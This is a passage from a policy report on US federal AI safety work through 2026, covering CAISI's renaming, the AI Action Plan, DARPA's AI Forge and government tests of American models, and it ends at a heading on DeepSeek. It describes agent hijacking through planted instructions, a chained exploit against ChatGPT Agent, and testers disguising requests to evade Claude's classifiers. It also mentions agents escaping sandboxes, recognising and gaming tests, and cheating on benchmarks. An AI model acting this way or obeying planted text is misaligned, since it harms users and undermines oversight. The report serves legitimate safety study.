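AISI's old name lasted longest in the consortium, which kept the word "Safety" until May 2026. That autumn, CAISI changed its own name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), this time probably for a reason unrelated to the agency's mission.

On 29 September, Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. It kept the government's existing legal definition of AI, as Space.com explained in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a report on how NASA was carrying out the order. A system can therefore count as "super intelligence" without being more capable than before. Within a day, NIST had changed the heading of its main AI page to *Super intelligence*.

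On 13 November the Pentagon likewise renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, and said that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* noted that the order did not require changes to regulations, contracts or grants.

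CAISI's second renaming was much closer to pure relabelling than its first. Lutnick published a new mission with the 2025 name, whereas the 2026 name followed a government-wide change of vocabulary. The important change that autumn was in who supervised the staff.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

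Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, a senior Commerce official told The Information. That would have been around April, when Burns lost the directorship. By June, White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments and to take down an announcement about working with three companies, Hindustan Times reported.

The Associated Press described the change in November as a request that CAISI officials report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The reports differ on how formal the arrangement is, and neither names the staff involved, but both describe supervision moving away from Commerce.

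Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter and mute findings in deference to the technology industry. This concern is reasonable because a civilian agency's technical findings can be inconvenient to a government that promotes the companies the agency tests. But neither report gives an example of the White House changing a test result. The pause in publication makes such interference harder to detect because outsiders cannot compare CAISI's conclusions with officials' later statements.

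Others argued that closer ties to the president's staff could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since it had $10 million and no permanent director. Closer ties would also help if a test revealed an urgent danger, because the people who received the result could act on it. But influence that depends on an informal arrangement can disappear when the officials involved leave or lose interest.

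The White House's involvement also makes it harder to describe the change as a retreat. In early 2025, layoffs and an aversion to the word "safety" threatened AISI. By mid-2026, CAISI was losing control of its work partly because powerful officials had begun to consider that work important. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were pressing for security to play a larger part in evaluating models, according to Hindustan Times.

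Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit within NIST, MeriTalk reported in July 2026. Lutnick changed the institute's name and mission by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same. A statute could fix CAISI's tasks and its place in the Commerce Department, and require regular public reports. It would not by itself provide a larger budget or a director, and if it simply copied Lutnick's list, the omission of discrimination, privacy and synthetic content would become harder to reverse.

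## The AI Action Plan's research and evaluation promises

Seven weeks after Lutnick renamed AISI as CAISI, the White House gave it much more to do in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan mentions CAISI 17 times, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on the security of advanced AI. Kratsios's office led the drafting, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing at which he was the only witness.

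Most of the plan is about building faster, with fewer rules, more data centres and more exports of American technology. But the full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, also recommends work on understanding AI systems, testing them and making dangerous DNA harder to obtain. These recommendations count as safety work because they aim to prevent serious harm, even though the White House avoided the phrase. They are only recommendations, and none comes with a sum of money. Only one, a proposal for twice-yearly meetings, has a timetable.

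### Interpretability, control and robustness

The White House said this research matters because developers know in general terms how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Its behaviour is therefore hard to predict, which makes the model hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake".

Besides interpretability, the plan covers control and robustness, which the House Science Committee defined as keeping AI systems under human control and making them able to withstand attacks from adversaries. The White House recommended three actions:

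- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, would lead a technology programme on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.
- The next national strategic plan for AI research would give the same subjects priority.
- The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners would organise a hackathon in which American academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

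In a 2024 memorandum, Biden had directed eight departments and agencies to prioritise safety research. Trump's plan was more specific, naming a programme, a lead agency and two partners, but its justification was more military. The research could still benefit civilians, because a method for finding out why a model made a decision would be as useful to a hospital as to an army.

### Testing and measurement

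The White House also wanted to build an "evaluations ecosystem". NIST and CAISI would write guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. Several science agencies would support research on measuring AI systems, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The Energy Department and NSF would pay for testbeds, which are secure real-world settings for trying out AI in fields such as farming, transport and health care. The Commerce Department would convene NIST's AI consortium to develop better measurement techniques.

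Only part of this is safety work. The White House wanted the testbeds to help researchers bring new systems to market, so a testbed for farm machinery might do more for productivity than for safety. Research on measurement more clearly counts as safety work, because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

In the same passage, the White House wrote that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This is an unexpected opening for regulation, because a regulator could give a voluntary test legal weight without a new statute. But "explore" does not commit regulators to using evaluations, and the plan sets no date.

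### Weapons risks and biosecurity

The recommendation closest to AISI's original work was for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The White House added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, along with "novel security vulnerabilities", to the three risks Lutnick had named in June.

The AI Action Plan justified testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have. In Paris, Vance had said the danger came from hostile users of AI, and this argument gave a government with his priorities a reason to look for dangers in its own companies' products. The White House also told CAISI to evaluate adversaries' systems, which it did in its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers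 so that the government could keep its evaluations up to date.

The plan's strictest recommendation concerned DNA. Someone who gets a pathogen's design from an AI model still has to obtain the genetic material, and companies that synthesise it can refuse to sell. The White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers' identities. It asked for enforcement mechanisms in place of "voluntary attestation", under which institutions declare that they comply. It also wanted suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, which would make it harder for a buyer refused by one company to buy from another. The screening requirement would be binding, unlike most of the plan's safety-related items, but it would apply to research institutions and not to AI developers.

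Other recommendations would prepare the government for failures and attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead a new center for sharing information about AI security threats, and federal cybersecurity officials would add AI systems to their instructions for responding to incidents. NIST would consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline for forensic evidence. Lutnick had left synthetic content out of CAISI's mission, so this would return a small part of the subject to NIST, mainly to help courts.

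### Recommendations that cut the other way

The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST produced this voluntary guidance under a 2020 law to help organisations identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. After such a revision, an organisation could still check its hiring software for racial bias, but the government's main guidance on AI risk would give it less reason to.

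The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* objected that bias in AI is "a proven, measurable phenomenon" which affects people in health care, housing and hiring. The federation also thought that dropping climate change would ignore the environmental costs of large AI systems. The objection about bias is stronger on safety grounds, since a system that wrongly denies people medical care does serious harm even if it poses no threat to national security. The recommendation clearly supports the narrowing reading because it removes social harms from a document the White House otherwise left alone.

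A less noticed item could have had more effect on companies. The White House called for a review of all Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to ensure that they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted the commission to reconsider its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, which were already binding on companies, and to seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. These orders and decrees concern consumer protection more than catastrophic risk, but some consumer harms also fall under AI safety.

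Under the plan's broader deregulatory measures, the budget office would work with agencies to repeal or revise rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and would consider a state's AI laws when deciding on AI-related funding. New purchasing rules would limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that this phrase has no standard definition. The rules might still produce some useful disclosure because, according to the House Science Committee, developers could comply by releasing information about their models, such as evaluations.

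### The reception by safety-minded institutes

Groups that worry about advanced AI welcomed much of the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the evaluations of frontier models first and interpretability second. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called the lack of insight into how models work a serious national security risk and praised the plan for proposing research on it. The Federation of American Scientists called the plan's attention to interpretability "a promising step".

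Some of this praise came from groups that saw their own ideas in the plan. The federation had submitted proposals to the White House and wrote that the plan echoed several of them. IAPS had also submitted comments. Even so, these groups would have had little to welcome if the administration had abandoned AI safety.

Their main worry was funding. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the plan would remain "aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines", and found its ambitions hard to reconcile with deep cuts to budgets and staff across the government. Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the three executive orders Trump issued with the plan covered only its promotional side: ideological neutrality in federal purchasing, exports of American AI and permits for data centres. She asked whether the security recommendations would get their own orders, since agencies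 with fewer staff and less money would have to choose what to carry out.

Her colleagues also found gaps in the plan's content. Oscar Delaney thought it included few transparency measures for American developers, whose unreleased models may be ahead of anything an adversary has. He suggested legal protection for whistleblowers. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien argued that the focus on racing China downplayed the danger to both countries from powerful AI systems "operating outside of any human's control". They suggested that the two governments could agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to control, such as reasoning written in human language.

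This last criticism is fair for the plan's foreign policy, which proposes no joint safeguards with China. It is less fair for the research section, where control is one of the three priorities. DARPA's programme has since shown that officials took "control" to include controlling AI systems that act against their operators' wishes.

### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF launched the programme as AI Forge on 1 June 2026, just over ten months after the plan. They developed it in close collaboration with CAISI. The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), describes 15 research challenges covering interpretability, control and robustness. The challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

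In its research agenda, DARPA treats loss of control as a practical engineering problem. One challenge is that models may have training objectives that do not capture what people wanted, or skills that work in training but fail catastrophically in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high.

Another challenge is to build secure sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an AI agent can do. Designers should assume the agent may be untrustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. DARPA's example is an automated scientist that exhibits "rogue behavior" and must be kept from causing physical or digital harm. Checking every action in advance could make the system too slow, so researchers might require approval only for high-stakes actions and review the rest afterwards. DARPA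 also wants evaluations that predict how agents will behave in real use, because a capable agent can recognize that it is being tested and game the result.

The interpretability challenges are similarly ambitious. Many current methods show only that a feature of the input was associated with a model's answer. DARPA wants researchers to identify the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. It also wants automated tools that explain a model's behaviour to different kinds of users, but warns that such tools could produce fluent but false explanations and lead people to trust a system too much. Researchers would also have to trace the causes of failures that emerge only after a long series of actions, and do so without access to the model's internals.

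AI safety researchers have worked on these problems for years, so the agenda is strong evidence that safety work was relabelled. It also partly resolves the doubt about whether CAISI's work still covered loss of control over American systems. With AI Forge, CAISI is helping to direct research on loss of control over systems the US government intends to use. However, this doesn't oblige CAISI to test any American model for the problem.

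The programme's main purpose, national security, is narrower than its subject matter. DARPA argues that national security needs AI that works in life-or-death conditions and at speeds beyond normal human oversight, and that companies neglect the resulting problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. This argument is convincing for an agent that must move between classified and unclassified data without leaking anything, but less convincing for sandboxing in general, since companies also lose money and trust when their agents escape. The programme's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 13 government sponsors, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. NSF's *AI Forge* gives another motive for the research, that it can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies.

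Civilians may still benefit from the results. Teams are supposed to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which would let a company or a foreign university use it. However, only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project.

### How much money, and how soon

DARPA told universities in its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), to expect several awards a year, for projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more lasting up to a year each. The first round had a lower ceiling of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overhead, according to GovSignals. Ten projects at that ceiling would cost $15 million, plus computing costs, which could be considerable for frontier-scale experiments.

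NSF has committed more money to other parts of the plan. The House Science Committee lists up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with the help of AI, and $75 million towards a set of open AI models for science, to which the chipmaker Nvidia is adding $77 million. These multi-purpose investments are not directly comparable with one-year research grants, but they suggest that the plan's promises on AI for science received money faster than its promises on understanding and controlling AI.

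Universities were interested. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's main page, reports nearly 130 responses to the request. Each university may submit one short proposal per round to Riverside Research, which runs the selection. A governing council then chooses teams to present their ideas in person or online, and picks the winners. New rounds should follow about every six months.

By late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 institutions participating in AI Forge but no active projects or published outcomes. On 24 October, DARPA's page still listed no awards. Since each project runs for 12 months, the first teams are unlikely to finish before autumn 2027. The programme has a detailed agenda, but it had yet to show any research results more than a year after the White House proposed it.

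DARPA also funds related work outside AI Forge. In February 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, whose conclusions can be checked by logical proof. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reported DARPA officials as saying that current systems built mainly on machine learning typically have weak assurance and lack real safeguards. Daigle did not connect CLARA with the plan, so the programme is better evidence of wider federal interest in reliable AI than of progress on the plan's recommendations.

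### NIST's evaluation work

NIST has made more visible progress, mainly on measurement. According to NIST's own summary, NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. To see why, suppose an AI model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on those questions is exactly 80%, but that is only an estimate of how it would do on thousands of similar questions, and the evaluator has to say how uncertain the estimate is. Two models with slightly different scores may not differ at all in ability.

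A companion document, NIST AI 800-4, covers practices and challenges after an AI system's release, drawing on practitioner workshops and a review of published research. It fills a gap in the plan's emphasis on evaluations, because testing before release cannot anticipate everything users will do. Both documents deal with methods and place no duty on developers.

CAISI has also made agreements that could put evaluations to use. NIST says CAISI will help evaluate AI at the procurement stage for a service called USAi, under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing. As a buyer, the government has influence without passing a law because it can reject products that perform badly, but this influence does not extend to models it does not want to buy. CAISI has signed a separate research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation.

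The agent standards initiative that Kratsios promoted in New Delhi goes beyond the plan's specific recommendations on evaluation. NIST describes an initiative with the same aims of ensuring that the next generation of AI can act securely for users and work with other systems. Secure agents would improve safety, though NIST also presents the work as a way to encourage adoption.

The international network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement. Like CAISI, the network dropped "safety" from its name but continued technical work on testing. The list is stronger evidence of joint activity than Brookings' statement that CAISI still convened the network.

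### Progress by December 2026

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. On that schedule, they should have finished by July 2026. The table gives the latest evidence for each main item. Agencies may or may not have delivered the items marked "Not checked".

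| Item | Agency | What existed by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, NSF, CAISI | AI Forge, launched in June 2026; no active projects in late August and no awards mentioned in October | DARPA; GovSignals |
| Priority in the national AI research plan | White House science office | A request for public comments from April 2025, before the Action Plan; not checked after January 2026 | House Science Committee |
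| Hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF | Not checked | None |
| Help for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, CAISI | Agreement to support evaluation during federal purchasing | NIST |
| Science of measuring AI | NIST, Energy, NSF | NIST AI 800-3 and 800-4; research agreement with OpenMined | NIST |
| Meetings at least twice a year | CAISI | Not checked | None |
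| Testbeds | Energy, NSF | Not checked | None |
| Evaluation of national security risks | CAISI, other agencies | Evaluations of American and foreign models | House Science Committee; NIST |
| DNA screening by federally funded institutions | Research funders, White House science office | Not checked; a bill on technical standards had passed a House committee | House Science Committee |
| Revision of the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Not checked | None |

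Progress is best documented where an agency already had staff or a budget for the work. NIST has long studied measurement, and AISI was testing models before Trump took office. AI Forge was new, and its organisers needed a workshop, a call for universities and a selection process before any research could begin. The DNA screening bill would direct NIST to support the development of standards, but it would not by itself impose the duty that the White House recommended.

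The recommendation to recruit leading AI researchers also proved difficult to carry out, because officials removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director within days of his appointment.

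## Testing American models before release

CAISI could begin one of the action plan's tasks immediately because, under its earlier name, AISI, it had been arranging tests of unreleased American models since August 2024. Its agreements with developers remained in place after the change of government and the renaming, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. This testing is the best evidence that the federal government continued its safety work after January 2025. The strength of that evidence depends on what federal testers do in an evaluation and what developers do with the findings.

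### From agreement to release

An evaluation starts with a memorandum of understanding, which a developer signs voluntarily. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed what CAISI gets from these agreements:

- privileged access to models before and after their release;
- confidential sharing of results, so that developers can improve their safeguards and CAISI can improve its methods;
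- a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that testers may probe a model for security flaws and jailbreak it, which means wording requests so that it answers what it should refuse.

The developer then gives CAISI the model, "frequently" in a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, testers learn that its safeguards worked, but not whether it has the dangerous knowledge. Removing the safeguards lets them measure that knowledge directly. They can then attack the protected version to find out how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

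CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics to measure a model's general ability. For national security, it assesses whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. Research organisations such as SecureBio and RAND have agreements with CAISI that allow partners to share private benchmarks. These are useful because the model's developer has never seen them, so the model cannot have learned the answers.

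AI agents need a further kind of test because they read emails and files that other people wrote. An attacker can plant instructions in them to make the agent act against its user, which is called agent hijacking. To test for this, CAISI's staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built an automated system that searches for effective attacks and refines them, so that staff can measure how much effort it takes to defeat each model. According to NIST, security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

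Specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. AISI set it up in November 2024 with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, they were to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments. Their subjects included nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

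Biden's officials created the taskforce to carry out his October 2024 memorandum on AI. It has grown under Trump, and by May 2026 had participants from more than 10 agencies. At least this part of the memorandum's work therefore continued, whatever the memorandum's legal status.

Some testing can take place in classified settings. This is necessary when the right answer is secret, because an evaluator without access to weapons data may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake. The taskforce also passes findings to national security agencies for their own use.

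At the end, CAISI gives its results to the developer in confidence. The developer decides what to repair and when to release the model.

### What the government cannot do

NIST does not describe the agreements as giving CAISI the power to demand a model, order a repair or delay a launch. It calls the changes companies make "voluntary product improvements". A company could therefore release a model despite an alarming test result. The pre-release review that Trump added in June 2026 is also voluntary.

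CAISI's position is also insecure because it lacks a permanent legal basis. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide one, but none had passed by May 2026, when Tom's Hardware described them in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

AISI's testing under Biden had depended on the same consent, so these limits are not a retreat from his policy. The arrangement can still work if companies benefit from it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that governments have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling that helps the company withstand sophisticated misuse. Developers may also hope that cooperation will make officials less likely to impose binding rules.

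### The agreements, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes their purpose as research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the action plan.

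NIST did not publish a list of the changes, but its two announcements describe the work differently.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New partners | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Access to models | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Main concern | Capabilities and safety risks | Capabilities and national security risks |
| Feedback to developers | Possible safety improvements | Voluntary product improvements |
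| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Foreign competition | Not mentioned | A subject the government wants to understand |

The second announcement never uses the word "safety", which appears throughout the first. The stated purpose of testing became narrower, but the access that makes it possible did not change. Microsoft kept some of the older, broader language. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the tests would help reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

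Journalists disagreed about how much had changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first, whereas Tom's Hardware found that the center's core work had stayed largely the same since the Biden administration. Tom's Hardware is more accurate about the testing itself, which had never stopped, but Axios was right that the administration had become willing to publicize it.

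Tom's Hardware also reported that every major American frontier developer now took part, but its count of five companies did not include Meta. Anthropic was among the five, and kept a renegotiated agreement with CAISI while fighting the Pentagon in court.

### More than 40 evaluations

The total of 40 evaluations that CAISI announced in May does not show how many models were tested before release. NIST gave the figure directly after a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so an unknown share of the evaluations came after the public already had the model. NIST said that some of the evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased, but it did not name any model. It also did not explain what counts as one evaluation, so a test of one model for three kinds of risk could count once or three times.

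It is also unclear how many of the 40 evaluations took place under Biden, but the total is well above the two-model target in his memorandum. Unless almost all of the evaluations came after the models' release, CAISI has done more pre-deployment testing than the memorandum's minimum.

### The withdrawn announcement

Later in May, the link to the 5 May announcement led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and then began redirecting to CAISI's website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News. NIST had already emailed the same text to its subscribers, so the deletion did not keep the agreements secret.

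Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. In the June story republished by Hindustan Times, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI testing.

The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a three-way fight over that order between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who sided with industry. The fight began after Anthropic's Mythos, a model able to carry out cyberattacks, alarmed Washington. The Commerce Department publicly claimed a role when it announced its agreements on 5 May, but other officials wanted to decide who would have that role. The withdrawal therefore looks more like a struggle over who would control the testing than a decision to end it.

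The agreements probably stayed in force, though the evidence is indirect. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that the deletion did not necessarily mean the government had cancelled the programme. In June, the Journal's sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. In October, CNA reported that the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. None of these reports mentions a cancelled agreement, but none confirms that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have provided specific models since May. The evidence for continuity is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work with CAISI is publicly documented.

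### ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented federal test of an American system was of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the center's staff understand how the system worked. OpenAI released the product in July 2025, and the staff attacked the released version that same month.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in an OpenAI agent. At first the testers thought that the product's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting the flaws. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which got past those protections about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the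 user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI reported the problem at once, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The testers needed knowledge of both conventional cybersecurity and language models to find this attack. A specialist in only one of these subjects might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, as CAISI's team first did. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

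However, CAISI found the flaws after the product was available to the public, so the case only partly counts as pre-deployment evaluation. Early access helped the testers prepare, but the released version still had the flaws. They also threatened the security of OpenAI's customers, and had little to do with the weapons risks that dominate CAISI's mission.

Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that it responds quickly. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is three short paragraphs long. It confirms that CAISI's work led to "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' websites and gives no technical information, so it does not independently document the success rate or the speed of the repair.

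### Tests of Claude's safeguards

Anthropic describes a clearer case of testing before release. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released them. The company gave the testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also shared internal documents and let them see the scores its filters assigned to their requests, which showed how close each attack had come to succeeding.

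The government testers found several ways to disguise a harmful request so that the filters missed it. Anthropic fixed some of these weaknesses individually, but one attack led it to restructure its safeguards, because similar attacks would still have worked if it had blocked only that one. The restructuring was a more substantial result than the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent, which fixed only one faulty part.

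Anthropic does not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from American work. The division of labour is clearer at OpenAI. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, while CAISI worked on agent security.

UK AISI saw the reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitoring models and used versions of the company's models without some of their guardrails. Its staff met OpenAI's teams roughly once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end of the testing, getting past all the safeguards required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger.

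British staff therefore carried out some of the most thorough documented work on an American company's biological safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the work: helping governments understand the risks and helping developers secure their systems. The US government benefits from this work without paying for it. But an American company's agreement with a British agency is not evidence of American federal effort, and CAISI's share in the joint projects should not be overstated.

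### Nuclear safeguards

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic develop a classifier to detect attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. A private company would struggle to do this alone, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question is secret. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that the government contributed the specialist knowledge and the company contributed the technical skill. It also credits the department's national laboratories.

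Unlike most of CAISI's evaluations, this project has a known effect on a product that the public uses. Anthropic has deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early data suggested the classifier worked well in real conversations, though this is the company's assessment of its own safeguard. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could choose to build similar protections with the NNSA.

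### Whether more testing means more safety

An evaluation prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. In the 2025 cases, federal testers found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed, and the companies fixed them. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and they would have had little reason to publish one in which they rejected a finding or delayed a fix. These cases are therefore poor evidence of what usually follows an evaluation.

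The companies also had good commercial reasons to make these repairs. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI fixed them in one working day. Voluntary cooperation would face a much harder test if CAISI found that a model could give real help with a biological weapon and that the only reliable remedy was to delay its launch for months. Competitors would gain customers while the company waited. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes postponing a launch because of something CAISI found.

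Testing has some value even when a developer does nothing about the results. If CAISI learns that a new model is unusually good at cyberattacks, the taskforce can warn the agencies that defend government networks before criminals have the model. Publishing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, which is a strong argument for testing in private. But it does not justify withholding everything, because hospitals and electricity companies, which are not part of the taskforce, also need to know how capable attackers are about to become.

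The range of CAISI's tests matters as well as their number, because the center could complete another 40 evaluations without directly testing whether a model would act against its operators. When NIST described the center's national security evaluations in March 2026, it did not mention loss of human control, which Biden's memorandum had included. CAISI has published research on a related problem, agents that cheat on standard tests to get higher scores. An agent that finds an unintended way to meet its goal in a test may do the same in real use.

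Outsiders also have reason to want more than CAISI's assurance that a model is secure. The first of the center's focus areas in the March presentation was supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy. An agency with that job could be reluctant to announce that an American product is dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Publishing even a summary of each test would let independent researchers check CAISI's judgement.

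In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the reported halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

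AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this with federal crash tests for cars. Government researchers analyse the results, publish them and set national safety standards. Buyers can compare cars, and manufacturers know that a bad result may cost them sales. CAISI's tests are confidential, so they put no such pressure on AI developers, and the center cannot set binding standards.

UK AISI is a closer comparison because it also depends on companies' cooperation. On 1 December 2026 it published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, both completed a simulated attack on a company's computer network that British staff had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. UK AISI also disclosed the limits of the test, which had no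 human defenders and ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. A government can therefore warn the public about a model's abilities without losing the developer's cooperation.

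## Federal evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI keeps most of its results on American models private, but between September 2025 and July 2026 it published five evaluations of models from China. Part of the reason is that it did not depend on the Chinese developers' consent, whereas it does depend on developers' consent for unreleased American models. Four of the five evaluations covered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the fifth covered a model whose developer was due to release the weights within days. CAISI also had instructions from the action plan to evaluate Chinese systems.

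The five evaluations draw on four kinds of test:

- Capability tests measure how well a model performs tasks, from school mathematics to breaking into computers.
- Security tests measure whether an outsider can turn a model against the person using it, for example by agent hijacking.
- Safeguard tests measure whether users can get harmful help from the model.
- Political tests measure how often the model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's claims.

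Security and safeguard tests are safety work under almost any definition. A capability test can be safety work or market research, depending on which capability it measures. Defenders need to know how well a model can attack computers, but they have little use for its algebra scores.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

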